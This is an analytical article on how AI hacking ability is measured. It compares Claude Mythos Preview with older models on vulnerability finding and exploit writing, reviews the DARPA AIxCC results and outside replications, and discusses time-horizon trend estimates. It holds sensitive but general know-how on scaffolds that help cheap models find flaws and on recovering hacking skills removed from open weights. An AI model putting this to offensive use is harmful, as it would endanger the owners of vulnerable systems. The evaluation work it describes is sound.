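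The helpers were useful because they understood what the programs were for. One program took pizza orders, and a user had to choose the crust, then the cheese, then the toppings. The automated tools reached 19% of its code, while the helpers, who knew how a pizza is made, reached 52%. The helpers only had to get the fuzzer to parts of the program that it couldn't reach alone, and could do this without recognising a flaw.

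Shoshitaishvili and colleagues chose programs that suited human helpers, and gave the helpers a short description of each program and software-generated suggestions. Those suggestions roughly doubled how many useful inputs people produced for programs with an obvious purpose. Helpers would probably add less on software with no text interface. But the experiment shows that an unchanged set of hacking tools can find many more flaws with unskilled help, so anyone investigating an apparently autonomous attack would need to rule out such help.

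### Adding language models

DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), let systems combine language models with the kinds of tools used in the CGC. In August 2025, its seven finalists competed to find and patch flaws in real open-source software. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, and the systems did not attack one another.

DARPA has corrected the results since announcing them. CyberScoop reported the original figures, 77% of flaws found and 61% patched, which were based on a total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA's updated *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the total as 63. The semifinal counts below come from DARPA (2024), and the semifinal total comes from a presentation by AIxCC's organisers.

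| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA's announcement describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found. A later study, *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), counts 25 real flaws instead of 18. Many of its authors belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta.

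Better models alone can't explain the rise between the two rounds. The teams had another year to work on their systems, and the organisers gave them more freedom and larger budgets. The organisers also changed the semifinal rule that a team could score for a patch only if its own system had proved the flaw. That rule had held back systems that were better at repairing flaws than at finding them.

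Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of what the models added. They ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the programs in the final. They ran it three times, for up to six hours per test program, and compared its findings with those of the finalists.

| Language of the software | Planted flaws | Found by fuzzing alone | Missed by fuzzing, found by a finalist |
|---|---|---|---|
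| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 |

A technique from before the CGC could therefore also have made 32 of the finalists' 54 finds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the other 22 largely to language models, because these were the most common addition to plain fuzzing. Three teams had built little more than basic fuzzing plus a language model, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing missed. The models could work out a complicated file format from the source code, or produce an input that stayed valid after the program decoded it. The untrained helpers did something similar for Mechanical Phish when they supplied the program with meaningful inputs.

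The figure of 22 may overestimate the models' contribution. Longer fuzzing or better starting inputs might have found some of these flaws, and the starting inputs for Java were poor. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information about which lines of code had recently changed, so it had far less to search. Most importantly, Zhang and colleagues did no ablation, so it is unclear how many of the 22 the finalists' systems would have found with their language models switched off.

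For repairs, they tried the reverse and gave a language model a simple scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a minimal agent that received proof of each flaw, correctly patched 31 of the 63 flaws. The general-purpose agent Claude Code patched 33. The finalists' more elaborate systems fixed some flaws that both agents missed, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents fixed. Experts who read the simple agents' patches found that about 40% of those that passed every automatic test were wrong, so relying on the tests alone would have greatly overstated the agents' success.

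As in 2016, the final scores reflected much more than technical ability. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Trail of Bits, scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to stability. Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori both stalled partway through, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Stalled systems earned no points in the AIxCC, whereas Mayhem had lost very few by being inactive in 2016. Spending on language models also closely matched the final ranking, but stalled systems stop spending too, so this is poor evidence that more model use improved results.

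### A new kind of system on simplified ground

The CGC was the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. A machine could now find a flaw, exploit it, repair it and decide what to do next without human intervention. Finding flaws automatically was not new, although an observer in 2016 could easily have thought it was. The main fuzzer was free software, and Mayhem had been finding bugs in real programs before the contest.

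Mayhem's ability to find bugs carried over well from DECREE to Linux, but exploiting them was much harder. Brumley describes a study in which Mayhem spent about five minutes on each of 37,391 programs for Debian, a version of Linux. It found 13,875 new bugs but produced only 250 exploits that gave control of a command line. Team Shellphish reported that Mechanical Phish could handle Linux programs only if they used a very limited number of system calls, and that it would need significant engineering before anyone could use it in the real world. The CGC result alone would have suggested that both systems could be used much more widely.

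*ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper by the team that won the AIxCC, contrasts the CGC's "contrived computer architecture" with the real software in the AIxCC. The AIxCC removed many of the CGC's simplifications, but not all. Its systems had the source code, which CGC systems did not, and the organisers supplied test programs for feeding inputs to each project. Five projects without such test programs did not count towards the scores. The organisers also knew how to trigger the flaws they had planted. The real flaws that the finalists found are better evidence of ability outside a contest, although nobody knows how many others they missed.

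## Changing the model while the scaffold stays the same: Claude Mythos Preview

The other basic comparison keeps the scaffold and replaces the model. If an old and a new model get the same tools, budget and targets, any difference in results should come from the models. Anthropic made such a comparison when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and described the model as a large advance in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available.

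Within days, security companies replied that older and far cheaper models could do much of the same work. The disagreement came largely from testing different parts of the job. Finding a flaw means locating it in a large body of code. Recognising it means seeing what is wrong once someone has pointed to the right code. Exploiting it means building an attack that uses the flaw, usually to take control of a program or machine.

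### Anthropic's comparison with Opus 4.6

Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret, and outsiders could check little of the report at the time.

The most informative evidence was an exploit-writing test. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to turn those flaws into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on another 29.

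Carlini and colleagues don't say how many attempts Mythos Preview made, so its success rate is unknown. But even if it made ten times as many attempts as Opus 4.6, its success rate would still be about nine times as high. They also give no token budgets. On AISI's cyber ranges, a tenfold increase in tokens improved results by at most 59%, so a larger budget alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

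The test was easier than attacking a real browser because its target imitated one part of Firefox and left out the sandbox, which is meant to keep a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Both models had this advantage, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But the 181 exploits could not have taken over an ordinary user's computer by themselves.

A scaffold tuned to the newest model could also have exaggerated the gap. That is less of a worry for Anthropic's searches for new flaws, which gave the general-purpose agent Claude Code a short request to find a vulnerability, the same simple setup Anthropic had used with earlier models. Still, Anthropic sells access to its models, and it chose both the tests and the older model for comparison.

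### AISI's test on a cyber range

AISI tested Mythos Preview on its 32-step corporate range, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours to complete. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs for each leading model, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Runs that finished the attack | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
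| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. Its three finished runs alone are weak evidence, because if the two models were equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would still get all three successes about one time in ten. The six-step difference in the averages is more convincing because it uses every run, although some steps are much harder than others.

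The range had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. Mythos Preview also failed to complete AISI's industrial range, but it got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

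### The sceptics' argument

The best-known reply came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model" (a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors). He pointed out that Anthropic's scaffold helped a lot by having the model rank files by how likely they seemed to contain flaws, letting it run the software to test for suspected flaws, and passing each report to a second agent for checking.

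AISLE had been running a similar system since mid-2025 with models from several companies, and Anthropic's had not consistently done best. The system had found 15 previously unknown flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that the older Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, but wrote that it was much worse at writing exploits.

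Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* similarly concludes that public models already had the basic abilities, and that the hard part was checking the models' findings and deciding which ones mattered. Vidoc, which sells a code-security product, ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opencode, an open-source agent, on patched flaws from Anthropic's announcement.

### Recognising a flaw

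AISLE's main test used a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets an attacker take full control of certain servers. Mythos Preview had found and exploited it. Fort copied the faulty function out of the program, added an explanation of where its data came from, and gave this to eight small or cheap models, with one request each and no tools. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

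The models did worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a freely available model, explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, classified the faulty OpenBSD code as safe. On a simple exercise in spotting a false alarm, GPT-OSS-120b failed and the smaller GPT-OSS-20b passed. Fort calls these results "jagged", meaning that no model was best at everything and larger models were not reliably better.

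Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that AISLE's requests made the flaws far easier to spot by describing how they worked. Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools, so it competes with AISLE.

Chase Brower, a reader, raised a more damaging objection. He gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on both versions and added the results to his article. All 18 runs on the faulty code reported a flaw, but so did 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Across the six models, a warning therefore raises the odds that the function is faulty by a factor of only 1.5.

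Only GPT-OSS-120b gave the right answer in all six runs, but one reliable older model is enough to show that recognising the FreeBSD flaw did not require Mythos Preview. The evidence on recognition favours the sceptics, because older models could already recognise the flaw once a person or some software showed them the right code.

### Finding a flaw

Semgrep removed the hints and gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, with a general request to find a vulnerability. It ran each model eight times per file, and none of the 80 runs described either flaw fully and correctly. The models did much better when Semgrep narrowed the task to the faulty function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then identified the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs.

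Vidoc also began with the right file, but it had the model divide the file into pieces and then sent a separate agent to examine each one. Each agent could also look at the rest of the code. One of Vidoc's published prompts names the exact lines to examine. Vidoc says the model chose those lines itself when dividing the file, rather than being given them as a hint.

| Model and method | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenBSD flaw found |
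|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, whole file at once (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Opus 4.6, file in pieces (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4, whole file at once (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4, file in pieces (Vidoc Security) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Semgrep graded more strictly, which explains part of the difference. In seven of Semgrep's eight FreeBSD runs, Opus 4.6 named the right function, but only after reporting something else first. On OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 missed the right function in all eight of Semgrep's runs but found the flaw in all three of Vidoc's, and grading can't explain that result. The same model went from failure to success when the scaffold changed, as we would expect if elicitation explains the difference.

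Semgrep's test is limited evidence about Mythos Preview because Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions. With 95% confidence, eight failures rule out only success rates above about 31% per run. Anthropic's OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, so Mythos Preview might have failed Semgrep's test too.

Both companies chose the file with hindsight, whereas Anthropic had to search many files to reach the right one. This difference matters more for cost than for reasoning, since Anthropic's scaffold also assigned each agent a single file. Vidoc spent up to $30 per file. At that price, searching the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's core could cost about $1 million, so a real search would need a cheaper way to decide where to look. It would also produce false alarms from the other files, and Vidoc reports no false-alarm rate.

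AISLE's follow-up dealt with both problems. In it, Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a simple scanner that examines every file separately using cheap models. One request produces a briefing on the file, another looks for flaws, and several rounds of review try to reject false alarms. Three models appear in both of AISLE's tests of the FreeBSD flaw:

| Model | Faulty function flagged | Repaired function cleared | Faulty file flagged, with scanner | Repaired file cleared, with scanner |
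|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the scanner, the three models together cleared the repaired code in eight of nine runs, up from five, but caught the faulty code in six of nine, down from nine. They also had to read a whole file rather than one function, so the scanner probably helped more than these totals suggest. But the scanner's instructions were tuned to the broad class of flaw that includes the FreeBSD one, and Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw again.

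AISLE then scanned all of FreeBSD's core with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model of that generation. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 the scanner ranked highest and reported several real defects, including a 26-year-old memory error whose seriousness FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100 in total.

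This is good evidence that a cheap model can find unknown defects in a large codebase without being told where to look. But AISLE used coding assistants for the final examination, and if these ran on stronger models, some of the judgement came from those models. The whole-codebase scan also doesn't show that the Mythos flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 findings AISLE examined.

An independent rerun shows how much this ranking matters. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches courses on such tools, ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely available models. Both seemed to miss the flaw. But when the researcher repeated the failing step, one model caught it in all 17 further scans and the other in 11 of 14 reviews. An analyst who stopped after the first run would have wrongly concluded that the models could not find the flaw.

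False alarms were harder to get rid of. One model's first run produced 30 findings, of which only one was a real defect, and not the one the researcher was looking for. Changing only the scaffold, the researcher added a check on whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, which cut the list to five. In a separate test, the check kept the Mythos flaw every time. It might work less well on code it wasn't built for.

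Anthropic's scaffold also helped its models avoid false alarms by letting them run the software and watch for memory errors. This check separates real memory flaws from imagined ones almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6, and that all of them were real. Mythos Preview was therefore not the first model to produce reliable reports, at least for flaws that cause a detectable crash.

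The fairest published comparison of models' ability to find vulnerabilities comes from Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points and graded the worst crash in each run, from tier 1 (an ordinary crash) to tier 5 (full control of the program).

| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250–275 | 595 |
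| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

With the same number of runs, Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many of the less serious crashes. That is a real improvement, but far smaller than the one in the Firefox exploit test. It might be smaller still after adjusting for token use, if Mythos Preview used more tokens per run.

Results from outside the laboratory can't show whether a gain came from the model or from the money spent running it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the AI progress research group Epoch AI, counted serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

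Epoch AI also describes the case of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that earlier AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools. AISLE makes a similar point about FreeBSD, where it credits itself and Anthropic with three security advisories each. This comparison is between two whole systems with unknown budgets, so it doesn't establish that their models were equally good.

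The improvement in finding flaws came partly from the new model and partly from better elicitation. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 under similar conditions, but scaffolds and spending also had large effects, and older models could find at least some of the flaws that had made Mythos Preview famous.

### Exploiting a flaw

The evidence that Mythos Preview is a stronger model is much more convincing for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 almost always failed to exploit flaws it had already found, so poor searching did not cause those failures.

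The exploit benchmarks from May 2026 support the same conclusion. They give the model a known flaw, so it doesn't have to find one. On ExploitGym, with the same scaffold and time limit, Mythos Preview succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6. When successes through unintended flaws are included, Cheng and colleagues reported 226 successes for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of about six. Mythos Preview did better on all three types of target, so the gain did not come from one unusual group of tasks.

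Neither AISLE nor Vidoc tested whether older models could write a working exploit. Fort asked his models to describe how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's defences were missing, and their answers were sensible. When he added that the obvious attack would not fit in the available space, none of them proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested alternatives, but nobody ran them. Fort accepts that this sort of creative engineering sets Mythos Preview apart, but expects giving the other models tools would narrow the gap.

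The benchmark results suggest a limit to how much tools could help. Opus 4.6 had tools on ExploitGym but achieved only about a tenth as many successes as Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a proprietary scaffold helped one other model reach the highest level on only two flaws, while Mythos Preview reached it on 21 in the common scaffold.

Human help could also narrow the gap. Carlini and colleagues mention that a security research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but with human guidance. Opus 4.6 therefore had part of the ability, and the person guiding it supplied the rest.

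Memorised solutions might explain some of Mythos Preview's successes on known flaws, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions for exploiting them. But memorisation is a hard way to explain one ExploitBench result, in which the model's exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. One of the benchmark's creators had privately considered the model's approach and dismissed it as too complex. Memorisation can't explain exploits for zero-days, although outsiders could inspect few of those.

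In *Mythos*, Semgrep says the biggest jump was in writing exploits, even though its own tests were about finding flaws. The evidence supports that view. Mythos Preview could regularly write exploits, while Opus 4.6, with the same general-purpose agent, could do so only rarely.

### GPT-5.5's similar results

Weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed to have caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as Mythos Preview in AISI's first test. Some sceptics took results like this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated.

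Mythos Preview had two versions, however. According to Epoch AI, some evaluators had tested an early checkpoint, saved before training was complete, while Project Glasswing's members received a stronger one. In AISI's tests, a newer checkpoint finished the corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. No model had finished the industrial range before.

The difference between three and six finished attempts is weak evidence on its own, because Mythos Preview would lead by at least that much nearly one time in five even if the two models were equally good. Exploit benchmarks show a clearer difference between the two models. Epoch AI concluded from these benchmarks that the released version of Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. It also concluded that some earlier comparisons had shown little difference because both models scored close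 to the maximum.

The tie between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is not evidence that an older model could have done the same. Opus 4.6 did not finish the corporate range in any of its ten attempts with the same token limit. GPT-5.5's result makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's performance on the range came from a technique known only to Anthropic. It also means that restricting Mythos Preview could keep attackers from writing exploits at its level for longer than it keeps them from getting through a weakly defended network.

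Because Mythos Preview has two checkpoints, comparing models by name can mislead. AISI notes that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what it can do, so two test results for "Mythos Preview" may come from different versions.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the role of specialised data

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these hacking skills, and that the skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, removing hacking material from a model's training should leave much of its hacking skill intact.

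In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried something close to this. To limit misuse, it removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

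The new model therefore still gained 48 points, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal. Most of the improvement evidently did not depend on the removed material, which fits Anthropic's account. But the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and it might have lowered the score more on a harder test, where the full model could have had a larger lead. The removal may also have missed some relevant material. Ordinary debugging lessons, for instance, teach much of what an attacker needs to know about memory errors.

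Kimi K3's low score suggests that general ability isn't enough by itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes K3 as strong on general tests but weak at exploits. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on output from an American model that contained little about hacking. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that K3 could get through a simulated network but took control on none of 41 browser-engine tasks, while the most capable models did so on about 20. Something in its successor's training must have supplied what was missing, even without the removed material.

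The gain most likely comes from post-training, the later stage of training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, which used far more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) across hundreds of types of task. METR treats post-training as enhancement of an existing model, so an analyst following its approach could call part of the gain elicitation. But Moonshot's post-training went well beyond light fine-tuning, so it makes more sense to count K3.1 Pro as a stronger model.

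The 81% is also a minimum, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. Zhuo and colleagues raised another open model's hacking scores with very little training, and an attacker might recover some of the lost 9.5 points with just as little.

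## Whether progress is on trend or above it

Mythos Preview and Kimi K3.1 Pro both did far better than the models before them. New models usually beat their predecessors, so whether a result is surprising depends on how fast results were already improving. For hacking, the main measure of that speed is growth in the *time horizon*, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

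### From task times to a doubling time

An evaluator first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of these times come from paid professionals, and the average counts only their successful attempts. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for each task length. One way to write such a curve is

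P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its 50% horizon), and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *b* = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

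The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works on the tasks. It also averages over large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Evaluators estimate a doubling time by plotting the horizons of the most capable models against their release dates and fitting an exponential curve. If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *D* months, it reaches *H* × 2^(*m*/*D*) after *m* months. For example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 8 months, it would be about 45 minutes a year later (16 × 2^(12/8)), compared with about 94 minutes if it doubled every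 4.7 months.

### AISI's estimates for hacking

In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. In February 2026, it estimated that they had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out.

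Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend. The two models appeared within weeks of each other, so their results provide almost no information about the slope of any new trend.

The tests also can't show how far above the old trend the two models are, because the tasks are too short. To locate a model's horizon, an evaluator needs tasks long enough for the model to start failing. AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the token limit was removed.

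We can be much more certain that the models were above the trend at all. If Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes lay on the 4.7-month trend, the horizon should have reached about 45 minutes by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An eight-hour task is more than ten times as long. AISI has few human timings for its longest tasks, and its estimates may be wrong, but they would have to be off by roughly a factor of ten for these results to be on trend. Sonnet 4.5 may itself have been somewhat below the trend line, which would make the gap smaller.

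The token limit lowers every model's horizon. AISI accepts this because recent models would otherwise fail too rarely for it to calculate a horizon. The limit probably also affects the trend. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit lowers their horizons more and may make progress look slower than it is.

But under the token limit, a model that needs fewer tokens for the same work will have a longer time horizon, even if an older model could have finished the same tasks with more tokens. This may explain part of the jump. AISI's compute study found that agents usually need millions of tokens to do an hour of human work, yet Mythos Preview completed eight-hour tasks with 2.5 million.

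AISI's results also understate what the models could do with better software, because its scaffold is simple. But a simple scaffold is less likely to cause differences between models.

### The latest estimates

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figure, with time horizons on METR's largely software tasks doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. AISI calculated the third row of this table from METR's earlier data.

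| Estimate from | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| February 2026 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 months |
| May 2026 | Largely software | 80% | 4.2 months (4.0 with Mythos Preview) |
| November 2026 | Largely software | 50% | 3.6 months |

The rows in the table differ in their tasks, success rates, models and periods, and METR and AISI use different scaffolds and token limits, so the table can't be read as one steadily accelerating trend. The choice of tasks affects estimates even within one organisation. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Anyone who compared the 89 days (2.9 months) with November's 3.6 months would mistake the effect of the new tasks for a change in the pace of progress.

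For a fixed set of tasks, doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons they are calculated from. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope, but one that grows with task length would change the slope. This could happen if more skilled people set the times for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

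Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's hacking tasks follow the same pattern, some of the rapid doubling at short horizons required little extra ability, and the later move from minutes to hours required more than the number of doublings suggests.

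A single new model is weak evidence of a change in trend. In January 2026, when the record 50% horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, held by Opus 4.5, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the high end would be far beyond anything Cotra had expected that year.

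METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours in November, which is close to Cotra's original guess. That doesn't settle whether the guess was right, because METR used harder tasks than before, and the same models might have had a longer horizon on the old ones.

### Was there a sudden jump?

On June 4, 2026, Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee that the latest models' hacking abilities followed "a longstanding trendline" and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum's six members include the makers of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) stressed that the trend was no reason to play down these abilities, but meant that governments could have foreseen them.

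Meserole's main evidence is a 2025 forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would be 87% in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at that time, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. This is good evidence that general programming ability was on trend, but the test doesn't measure hacking.

The other evidence concerns finding flaws. Meserole cites an AI system that found a flaw in the database SQLite in 2024, a university team that found 15 zero-days in spring 2025, and a Google agent that had found about 20 by that summer. These counts come from different teams with different targets and budgets, so they don't give a growth rate to compare with the 2026 results. They also don't cover exploit writing, where Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 was much larger than in finding flaws.

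Irregular described a "capability shift" in late 2025, months before Mythos Preview. Its evidence included a steep rise in scores on Cybench and on its own hard private tasks during the second half of that year. It added that the systems could not yet carry out fully autonomous break-ins.

Irregular could be right about the size of the change and Meserole about its predictability, because progress that stays on an exponential trend can still produce a very large change in six months. The two positions conflict only if the shift was faster than earlier hacking results implied. AISI's estimates are the most relevant evidence on that question, and they count against Meserole, at least for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

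On December 1, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in effect sided with Irregular in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which contains no planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Solving a range for the first time is important and may well be above trend, but a first solve doesn't establish that, because steady progress can also produce one. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any one of them fails. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95% and then to 98%, its chance of finishing the attack rises from 4% to 21% and then to 55%. An evaluator who records only whether models finish would see nothing for a long time and then what looks like a sudden breakthrough.

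Whether a result is above trend also depends on which trend is used as the baseline. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that general capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that is right, a hacking result could be well above the trend of 2024 and 2025 and still be no better than expected from the general acceleration.

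### A forecast for low and high elicitation

The forecast that Meserole cited also covered hacking. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues predicted scores on both SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. They first extended the trend in the best models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two chatbots' answers. They then used the past relationship between ratings and benchmark scores to convert each predicted rating into a score.

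Each benchmark had two forecasts. The low-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple scaffold, which gave them a command line, Python, a file editor and at most 2 million tokens. The high-elicitation forecast added the best publicly reported scores, which came from many different scaffolds.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast, January 2026 | Leading scores |
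|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 80% in early 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% by November 2025 |

The same method slightly overestimated progress in programming and greatly underestimated it in hacking. Pimpale and colleagues expected highly elicited agents to reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with a 95% confidence interval starting in April 2026. Opus 4.5 scored 89% in Anthropic's test in November 2025, about a year early, and Opus 4.6 reached 100% in February 2026, before the interval began. Even if the five tasks Anthropic left out counted as failures, Opus 4.6 would still be far ahead of the forecast for that month.

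This weakens the case that hacking ability was on trend, but it doesn't show that the models were stronger than expected. The high- and low-elicitation forecasts were 33 points apart on SWE-bench but only 11 points apart on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues thought the Cybench gap was small because people had put far less effort into getting good scores on it. Their "high elicitation" for hacking was therefore not very high, and some of the later rise probably came from better elicitation. They also warned that the forecast might be too conservative because it ignored the growing amount of computation models use while working on a task.

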